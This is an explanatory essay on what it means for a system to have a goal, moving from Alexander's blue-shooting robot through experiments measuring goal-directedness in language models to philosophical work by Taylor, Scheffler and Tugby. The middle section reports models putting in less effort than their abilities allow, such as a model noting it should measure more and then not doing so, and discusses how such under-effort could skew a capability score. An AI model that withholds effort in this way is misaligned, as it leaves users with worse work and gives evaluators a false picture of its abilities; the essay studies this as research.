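### A robot that shoots at blue

The network turned out to have a simple goal once somebody found the right test. Scott Alexander's essay *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* describes a machine for which each new test rules out another simple goal. The robot rolls forward, sweeps its camera around, and fires a laser wherever the level of blue in the image passes a threshold. Anyone watching it would say its goal was to rid the world of blue objects.

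Alexander then makes two changes. First he puts the robot in a room where a grey projector produces a hologram of a blue object. The robot ignores the projector and fires at the hologram, which has no effect. Then he covers the camera with a lens that reverses colours, so that yellow objects look blue. The robot doesn't remove the lens or allow for it, and starts shooting yellow objects. We can compare it with two machines that really have a goal concerning blue:

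| What somebody does | The robot | A machine that wants less blue in the world | A machine that wants to see less blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows it a blue object | Shoots the object | Shoots the object | Shoots the object |
| Projects a blue hologram | Shoots the hologram, with no effect | Destroys the projector | Destroys the projector or looks away |
| Fits the colour-reversing lens | Shoots yellow objects | Removes the lens or allows for it | Shoots yellow objects |

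Neither goal fits all three rows. Alexander compares adding exceptions for holograms and lenses to overfitting, which is like drawing an ever more complicated curve to pass through every point on a graph. "Shooting wherever the camera registers blue" fits every row, but it only repeats the program, and it makes the robot's own action the target, which MacDermott and colleagues advise against. Alexander concludes that the robot is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer", and that the goal of removing blue belonged to its designers.

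Being fooled by a hologram doesn't by itself show that a system has no goal, since a person might shoot at one too. Alexander therefore imagines that the robot also has a module with human-level intelligence that knows exactly how projectors work. The robot still fires at the hologram because nothing the module knows can affect the laser, whereas a person would stop once they understood what it was. Many of the wasps stopped repeating their visits after a few moves, so they are less like this robot than the story about them suggests.

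Wei Dai, a commenter on the essay, proposed a robot that behaves identically to Alexander's but does have a goal. It represents the world as a grid of coloured cells, predicts that any blue cell it shoots will change colour, and chooses the action that it expects to leave the fewest blue cells. It fires at the hologram forever because its prediction never changes. Only someone who looked inside the two robots could tell them apart, by finding a goal, a model and a choice between actions in Wei Dai's and just a threshold in Alexander's.

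### Separating effort from skill

Researchers now ask the same questions about language models, the networks behind chatbots, because people use them as *agents* that carry out tasks with many steps. A language model may fail from many starting points because it doesn't have the goal or because it isn't capable enough to reach it, and we can't use the robustness criterion to distinguish the two. A bad archer, for example, misses the target from almost everywhere but still has the goal of hitting it.

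Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, address this by defining goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses the abilities it has towards a given goal. Their score is

(R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

where R is the model's average result, R₀ is the average result of acting at random, and R* is the average it would get if it made full use of its abilities. A score of 1 means that the model did as well as it could, even if the result was poor.

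In one of Everitt and colleagues' tasks, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, chosen from up to five simulated ones, each 5 to 10 centimetres tall. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading has a random error of about a tenth of the height. Averaging nine readings cuts the typical error to a third. To find out how accurately the model could measure, they first asked it for the height of a single block. From this they calculated R*, the average tower height it could reach with that measuring skill. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. If R* is 17 centimetres and the model averages 16.5, it has gained 1.5 of a possible 2 centimetres over random choice, so it scores 0.75.

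The tests covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks. Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model took fewer readings of each block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then continued without taking any. Encouragement in the instructions improved the results a little, and telling a model that its answer didn't matter made them worse.

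Another task tested robustness more directly. The model had to build two towers of nearly equal height while the program replaced a fifth of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserted irrelevant passages from Wikipedia. No model did this perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very highly for goal-directedness, because they built as well under these conditions as one would predict from their separate abilities. The models ranked in roughly the same order across the tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about each model. But all the tasks involved blocks, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

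The score also assumes that a model tries harder on a small task than on a large one. If it made as little effort when measuring a single block, R* would be too low and the score too high. A model with a low score may still have goals. Developers often train models to keep their answers short, so a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing brevity. Everitt and colleagues accept this and claim to measure only how far a model pursues the goal in its instructions.

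### Reading a map from the network

Wei Dai's robot fired at the hologram because its picture of the world was wrong. A language model that takes a wrong turn might likewise be pursuing its goal with a faulty internal map. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) investigated this possibility by combining tests of behaviour with measurements inside the network.

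Arghal and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, a text picture of a maze and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time. The mazes were between 7 and 15 squares wide and ranged from open floors to dense walls. The model made ten attempts at each of 300 mazes. It always chose the best available move in open grids, but did so only 66.6 per cent of the time in the densest mazes. The researchers then rotated, reflected and transposed the mazes, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes made a significant difference, so the model wasn't just following a habit such as moving right.

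When a door blocked the way and the model needed a key to open it, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wasted moves were towards the key. In mazes with two equally short routes, it collected a useless key that lay on one of them 67.3 per cent of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from text about games that keys are worth having. Rotating the maze had not revealed this tendency, and they needed an object that looked like a goal to discover it.

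To look inside the model, they recorded the activity of its artificial neurons just before it began to reason about a move. They then trained a *probe*, a small separate network, to work out from this activity what was in each square. The probe identified about 70 per cent of the squares correctly. It was vague about walls, but placed the model and the goal less than two squares from their true positions on average. The result was an approximate map that they could compare with the model's moves:

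| Width of maze | Moves that were best in the real maze | Moves that were best on the decoded map | Wrong moves that were best on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right if the decoded map had been accurate. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the failures came from a poor map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This is plausible, but the table also gives reason for caution. At every size, the real maze predicted the model's moves at least as well as the decoded map did. If the model steered by the map, we would expect the map to predict its moves better. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the probe loses information when it must choose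 a single square for the goal, and the fit did improve when they allowed several candidate squares.

The probe could also partly predict the model's next moves. From activity recorded after the model had reasoned, it predicted the next move correctly 66.5 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. From activity recorded before the reasoning, it predicted all of the next five moves correctly 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for guessing. The model therefore seems to hold some information about a route before it starts to reason, though not a detailed plan.

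Reading a map from a network doesn't show that the network uses it, just as a table of responses can contain a map that a robot never uses. The direct test is to change the map and see whether the moves change. Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's internal activity with activity from a maze in which the goal or the model was elsewhere. The model's moves changed only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once, and only at the text describing the maze or just before the model gave its answer. Replacing the activity in single layers, at the kind of position where the probe had found the map, had no effect. Arghal and colleagues describe the causal link between map and behaviour as an open problem.

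### Does the measurement depend on the assumptions?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that we can't measure goal-directedness objectively by watching a system or by looking inside it, because both methods require the researcher to decide in advance what the possible goals are. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger. A tennis player might want to win, or to win within an hour. We can always make a goal more specific by adding another condition, and Rajcic and Søgaard see no general way to tell which version a system has.

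They add that the usual models treat everything except one agent as part of the environment. If two mice compete for the same cheese and one heads away from it, that mouse may be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell. The second mouse has to guess which, while the first guesses what the second will think. The calculations soon become too large to carry out.

Looking inside a system may not reveal its goal, because different systems can pursue the same goal using different internal arrangements. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained another program to tell from a network's numbers which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They also argue that a goal may lie partly outside the system. For example, a mouse may be searching for cheese even though it only recognises something yellow. They conclude that a score measures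 how well a researcher's model fits a system rather than a property of the system itself, and they recommend watching how agents behave in realistic simulations.

Arghal and colleagues cite this critique as a reason to look inside a model as well as at its behaviour. Looking inside only partly answers the critique, because their probe also relies on categories chosen in advance. It classified each square as the model, the goal, a wall, an open square or padding outside the maze, so it could not have shown that the model was keeping track of a key.

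A better reply is that researchers' assumptions determine which goals they compare, but not the result. Langosco and colleagues chose to compare the coin with the right-hand end, and the network could have gone to either. They could also test whether a system's goal is a line or something yellow, which is much the same question as whether the mouse wants cheese. An experiment can favour one of two proposed goals whenever they call for different behaviour in a situation we can arrange. If they call for the same behaviour in every possible situation, it is unclear what the disagreement is about, unless it concerns the system's internal workings, as with the two blue-shooting robots.

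The experiment with 1,000 networks is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it shows only that one program could not recognise a task from the raw numbers of many different networks. Arghal and colleagues studied one network while it was running, and did not need a method that worked on others.

Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures may be useful if researchers state their assumptions and apply them only in suitable settings. They still object that nobody can list every goal a system might have, so the tests may fail to rule out a rival goal that nobody thought of. For example, GPT-OSS-20B had reached the goal in every run with a locked door, and its pursuit of keys looked like good planning until researchers removed the door and made the key useless.

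## A search for something that is not there

The language model that picked up a useless key did get a key, but people often look for things they have no chance of finding. Suppose a woman's house keys fell into a bin and an incinerator melted them. She doesn't know this, so she checks her coat pockets, the kitchen drawers and the space under the sofa. If the phone rings, she answers it and then goes back to looking. Similarly, alchemists spent centuries looking for the philosopher's stone, a nonexistent substance that they believed would turn cheap metals into gold.

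The robustness criterion gives the wrong answer in both cases. If the keys have melted, the woman's search ends without them from every starting configuration, so the basin of attraction is empty and, by this criterion, she isn't trying to find them. The criterion may also give her a goal she doesn't have. If her searches always end with her sitting on the sofa, wherever she starts and however often somebody interrupts her, sitting on the sofa meets all three conditions for being her goal.

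No definition based on the outcomes a system actually reaches can distinguish a system that never reaches its goal from one that has no goal. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, calls this the *problem of failure*.

### Taylor and the cyberneticists

This problem affects two parts of the 1943 essay's account of purpose. Rosenblueth and colleagues defined a goal as a correlation with some other object or event, and they wrote that signals from the goal must direct the behaviour "at some time". The woman looking for her keys may meet the signal requirement because she saw them yesterday, but someone looking for the philosopher's stone can't, because it never sent anyone a signal.

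In its October 1950 issue, Philosophy of Science printed an attack on the essay, written by the American philosopher Richard Taylor, along with a reply and a rejoinder. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, objected to the definitions one by one. If behaviour is any change of an object with respect to its surroundings, a still object exhibits behaviour whenever other things move around it. The essay also never defined "correlation", which in ordinary use can mean either any mutual relationship or a constant one. Taylor's example of a constant one was the hands of a clock. He thought that either sense would fit the essay's argument. Even so, the example is awkward for the essay, which denied that a clock's movement was purposeful.

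Taylor also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate object without tacitly relying on human purposes. His most lasting objection was that people search for things that do not exist, and in those cases there is nothing for their behaviour to become correlated with.

Rosenblueth and Wiener, in *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, complained that their critic "emphatically object[ed]" to nearly everything in the essay. Their main example, which *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes, is a car that follows a man along a road in order to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis if mechanical sensors and controls steered the car instead of a human driver. In either case, an observer can watch whether the car turns when the man steps aside. Tugby reports that they answered the charge about human purposes by pointing out that a weapon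 could be organised to kill innocent people although its designer never intended this. Its goal would then differ from the designer's.

The car example does not answer the objection about missing objects, because the man is there. Suppose he slips into a side street and the car loses sight of him. A human driver might circle the block, looking for him where he no longer is. A simple homing car might stop, but an engineer could add a routine that made it circle too. Without a signal from the man, what the car does next depends on its internal workings, which the 1943 method excludes by design.

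In his rejoinder, Taylor accepted that he should have explained what he meant by purpose, but denied that the omission had weakened his criticisms. He also pointed out that the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had discussed a thesis virtually identical to the cyberneticists' in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* (1917), using the thermostat and the steam-engine governor as examples. Perry considered a moving body that slows to a stop. The state of rest is remarkable, but he saw no more reason to say that the body had moved for the sake of that moment than for any later one. The same reasoning applies to the woman on her sofa.

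Taylor himself explained purpose by desire and belief. An alchemist wants gold and believes that heating certain substances will help him get it, so he lights his furnace. He can have both the desire and the belief even if there is no philosopher's stone. Taylor used "belief" broadly. A man whose chair collapses under him had believed that it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair. Taylor added that people can learn what their purposes are without watching their own behaviour.

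This account can handle missing objects because desires and beliefs can be about things that don't exist. In *Intentional Inexistence*, Roderick Chisholm traces this idea to the nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano, who thought that only mental phenomena had this feature. Diogenes could have looked for an honest man even if there were none, but he could not have sat in a tub that did not exist. Yet a target-seeking torpedo that circles in an empty sea and listens for propellers also seems to be searching for a ship that isn't there. Anyone who agrees with Brentano must say either that the torpedo is not really searching or that it has something like a mind.

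### The cat at the mousehole

The philosopher Israel Scheffler divided the problem into two difficulties in 1959, and again in *The Anatomy of Inquiry* (1963). The first, the *missing goal-object*, affects any definition that relates behaviour to an existing thing. The second, *multiple goals*, appears when we try to avoid the first.

Scheffler considered Richard Braithwaite's theory, which identifies a goal from the circumstances in which similar behaviour has succeeded before. To allow for failure, Braithwaite could drop the requirement that the behaviour reach the goal, but then many goals would fit the same behaviour. Scheffler's example is a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which nothing emerges. Its crouching fits waiting for a bird as well as it fits waiting for a mouse.

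The obvious way to repair the criterion is to consider what would have happened under the right conditions. If the keys had been in a drawer, the woman would have found them. If a mouse had come out, the cat would have chased and caught it. The basin of attraction then has to include configurations that never occur, such as one in which the keys still exist. This extension is reasonable because the criterion already covered more starting configurations than anyone could try.

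Scheffler anticipated the problem with this account. If someone had put down a bowl of cream, the cat would have gone to it. That conditional is as true as the one about the mouse, so on this account crouching at a mousehole is also an attempt to get cream.

A defender can ask what prospect keeps the cat waiting. The cat will probably leave if it sees somebody block the hole, but stay if somebody empties every jug of cream in the house. Likewise, the woman would stop searching if she learned that her keys had melted, but not if she learned that her umbrella had. This test can identify a goal even when the system never achieves it. However, it works only on a system that can take in information about its goal. The thermostat with a reversed heater could not do this, and neither could a torpedo in an empty sea, because nobody could tell it that the sea was empty.

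### Fragile glasses and distracted cats

Philosophers have met the same problem with *dispositions*, which are properties such as being fragile, elastic or soluble. A glass can be fragile all its life and never break. The natural analysis is that a thing is fragile if it would break when struck. But a glass packed tightly in foam is still fragile, even though it won't break when struck.

Tugby argues that conditional definitions of goals fail in the same ways as conditional definitions of dispositions. Philosophers of dispositions call the troublemakers finks, antidotes and mimickers:

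| | Disposition | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| *Fink*: removes the property as soon as anyone tests for it | A device cuts the power to a live wire the instant something touches it | The owner offers a cat salmon just as the mouse appears, and the cat loses interest in the mouse |
| *Antidote*: leaves the property in place but blocks its effect | Foam protects a fragile glass | Strange shadows make a hawk miss the prey it is trying to kill |
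| *Mimicker*: produces the effect without the property | A foam dish is not fragile, but a man who hates the noise it makes when struck tears it apart | A hawk always wounds its prey, as if that were its aim, although it is trying to kill |

The foam dish comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who also proposed a way to deal with finks. He considers what would happen if the thing kept the inner property responsible for the disposition long enough to respond. The cat would have caught the mouse if its interest in mice had lasted another few seconds. But Lewis's proposal doesn't help with the packed glass, because the packing changes nothing inside the glass.

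Another repair adds the words "if there were no obstacles", but then we have to define an obstacle. Nobody could list them all, and if an obstacle is whatever prevents the outcome, the definition just means that the outcome would happen unless something stopped it. That is true of any outcome, including a marble climbing out of its bowl.

Some philosophers propose instead that a thing has a disposition if it would respond in a suitable proportion of cases. This proposal is close to the robustness criterion, with its wide basin of attraction. The proposal gives the right answer for the packed glass, which would break in many other settings, and for the woman, who would find her keys in most places she might have left them. It does less well with the cat, which might get the cream more often than the mouse, and with the search for the philosopher's stone, which would succeed in no cases.

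### Goals as powers

Tugby thinks conditional definitions have failed often enough to justify trying the opposite approach, though he doesn't claim to have proved that none could work. Since the 1990s many philosophers have treated dispositions as real properties, or *powers*, that we can't reduce to conditionals. On this view, the conditional "this glass would break if struck" is true because the glass is fragile.

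Tugby suggests that having a goal is a power of the same general kind. A complex system has a goal if it has the power to bring about an outcome from different starting points and can get around obstacles. This view needs no special treatment of failure, because a cat can have the power to catch mice and never meet one, just as a glass can be fragile and never fall. The view also allows having a goal to be a matter of degree, as one glass can be more fragile than another.

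A critic can object that saying only the tilting tray has the right power explains little about why the tray has a goal and the bowl does not. The critic can add that we would still have to run the same experiments to find out what power a system has. Tugby has a fair answer to the second objection, since a doctor can diagnose an infection from a fever without thinking that the infection is the fever. On the first, he allows that a system's goal-directed power may depend on the powers of its parts, so an engineer could still explain the tray by its camera and motors.

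Two other difficulties are harder to dismiss. If a power needs only a little flexibility to count as a goal, most or all powers will qualify, including the marble's, and Tugby leaves open where the threshold should be. He also acknowledges that it is unclear how his account would apply to an impossible goal, since a power is normally a power to do something possible.

### Implicit and explicit goals

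One response to such cases is to accept two kinds of goal-directedness. *Implicit goal-directedness* is a causal pattern in which a system's responses compensate for differences in its circumstances, so that its behaviour converges on an outcome, whether or not anything in the system represents that outcome. *Explicit goal-directedness* requires an internal state that represents the goal. Both differ from a function acquired through natural selection, because a behaviour can have the function of producing a result without being directed at that result in either sense.

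The two notions cover different cases:

| Case | Implicit goal? | Explicit goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Float valve filling a bath | Yes | No |
| Thermostat warming a room | Yes | Only if the lever's position counts as a representation |
| Tadpole's face becoming normal | Yes, for the defects it corrects | Only if its tissues store a target |
| Woman whose keys are in a drawer | Yes | Yes |
| Woman whose keys have melted | Only if we count what she would do if they existed | Yes |
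| Alchemist seeking the philosopher's stone | No | Yes |

The last two rows differ because the keys could have survived. We can describe an ordinary house with the keys in it and ask what the woman would do there. To describe a world containing the philosopher's stone, we would have to change the laws of chemistry, which makes it hard to say what anyone would do. Mathematics provides an even clearer case. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes spent years trying to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a ruler and compasses. Ferdinand von Lindemann proved this impossible in 1882. Hobbes could not have succeeded however the world was arranged, so there is no success, even an imagined one, for his behaviour to converge on.

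The example of two freezers shows why something inside the system seems to be needed here. Suppose their keypads accept any number, and somebody sets one freezer to −300 °C and the other to −400 °C. Both settings are below absolute zero, about −273 °C, so neither freezer can reach its setting. Both run their compressors without stopping, and while nobody touches the keypads, they behave the same way in every physically possible situation. If they have different goals, the difference can only be in the stored numbers.

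The best explanation for why a stored "−300" stands for a temperature is that the same keypad works at other settings. If somebody enters −18, the freezer settles at −18 °C, and −300 gets its meaning from the same scale. An alchemist's idea of the stone also combines ideas of ordinary things, such as lead, gold and one substance turning into another. A representation of something impossible may therefore depend on successful representations of real things.

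The freezers also make explicit goals look less impressive, because a stored number is very different from an alchemist's desire. Someone who doubts that the number represents anything can say that both freezers simply run as hard as they can. Tugby makes a related objection to theories that require every goal-directed system to have representations, since simple ones hardly seem to have them. Recognising both explicit and implicit goals avoids this objection, because the float valve can have an implicit goal without representing it. But the question of when a system has a goal then has two answers, and the robustness criterion can be at most a test for implicit goals.

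### Two networks that catch the same blocks

If explicit goals depend on representations, two systems could behave identically even if only one had an explicit goal. The standard example is a lookup table like the earlier one for the robot looking for its dock, but with an entry for every possible sequence of sensor readings. A robot that followed this table would behave exactly like the searching robot. If somebody removed the dock from the building, both would visit every room they could reach and then stop.

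The searching robot's program compares each room with a stored description of the dock. Replacing that description with one of a sink would make the robot look for a sink instead. The second robot's table contains no such description, so redirecting that robot would mean rewriting a vast number of entries. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block used a similar table of conversations to argue that intelligence depends on how a machine produces its answers as well as on what they are. By a parallel argument, the second robot could have an implicit goal but not an explicit one.

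*A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017) compares two much smaller systems that differ internally. An animat is a simulated creature controlled by a small network. These animats lived in a grid 16 squares wide and 36 high, where blocks fell one at a time, drifting left or right. They had to catch blocks one square wide and avoid blocks three squares wide. Each animat had up to two sensors, two motors and four hidden elements between them, all either on or off. The networks started with no connections, and a computer program bred the most successful ones with random changes for 60,000 generations. Of 50 separate populations, 13 produced an animat that never made a mistake.

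Albantakis looks closely at two of these, each with two hidden elements. In the first, signals run only forwards, from the sensors through the hidden elements to the motors. In the second, the hidden elements also affect each other. The first animat has no feedback in its internal wiring, but it still works by feedback in the sense used so far, because its movements change what its sensors detect next.

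Neither network needs to store much about its surroundings. One way to measure this is to count the information about the blocks that the hidden elements and motors hold beyond what the sensors supply. In a similar task, even animats with ten hidden elements held only about 0.6 bits. Albantakis argues that this measure wouldn't settle the matter anyway, because it records a correlation that an observer has chosen to look for. The earlier experiments with a decoded map suggested that a network may contain information that doesn't affect what it does.

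She instead uses *integrated information theory*, a theory of consciousness that measures how far the parts of a system constrain one another. Its measure, Φ, is roughly the information lost by dividing the system at its weakest point. The hidden elements of the second animat have a Φ above zero, so under the theory they form a single thing with its own boundary. The first animat has a Φ of zero. In Albantakis's view, it is only a cascade of switches, and an observer could draw its boundary anywhere. She concludes that the first animat can't have goals of its own, because there is no system for them to matter to. She claims only that the second animat meets one of the requirements for having goals.

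The argument depends on integrated information theory, which many researchers reject. Even someone who accepts the theory might wonder why a goal has to matter to the system that has it, since a torpedo can pursue a ship without caring whether it hits. Albantakis accepts that a network with only forward connections could in principle do any task, given enough elements and time, but an integrated network can do it with fewer elements. When she and her colleagues set a harder task, catching blocks of sizes 3 and 6 while avoiding sizes 4 and 5, the animats evolved more integrated networks.

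Equal fitness does not mean identical behaviour either. The 13 successful animats used a variety of strategies, and a block of another size might have made the two networks act differently. A behaviourist, someone who judges systems only by what they do, can therefore say that the experiment does not weaken the behavioural view. If two systems differ in a way we care about, some new test will usually reveal the difference. For example, if somebody convinced the alchemist that the stone could not exist, he would put out his furnace, and an observer could see that.

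The behaviourist cannot appeal to further tests in the case of the lookup table, because it is designed so that no test of behaviour will separate the two robots. But the behaviourist can answer that the supposed difference then doesn't affect anything we could predict about them. On this view, saying that only one robot is looking for the dock describes how it works, and we already had words for that. The two freezers would likewise have the same goal, to get as cold as possible.

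Rosenblueth and colleagues sided with the behaviourists by leaving internal structure out of their method. Yet they based the concept of purpose on our awareness of voluntary action. They wrote that the purpose of a voluntary act is "a physiological fact" rather than a matter of interpretation, and that a person lifting a glass of water selects a purpose and the muscles follow automatically. If they were right, the woman's purpose in opening a drawer is a fact about her nervous system, even if nobody watching her could tell whether she wanted her keys or her umbrella.
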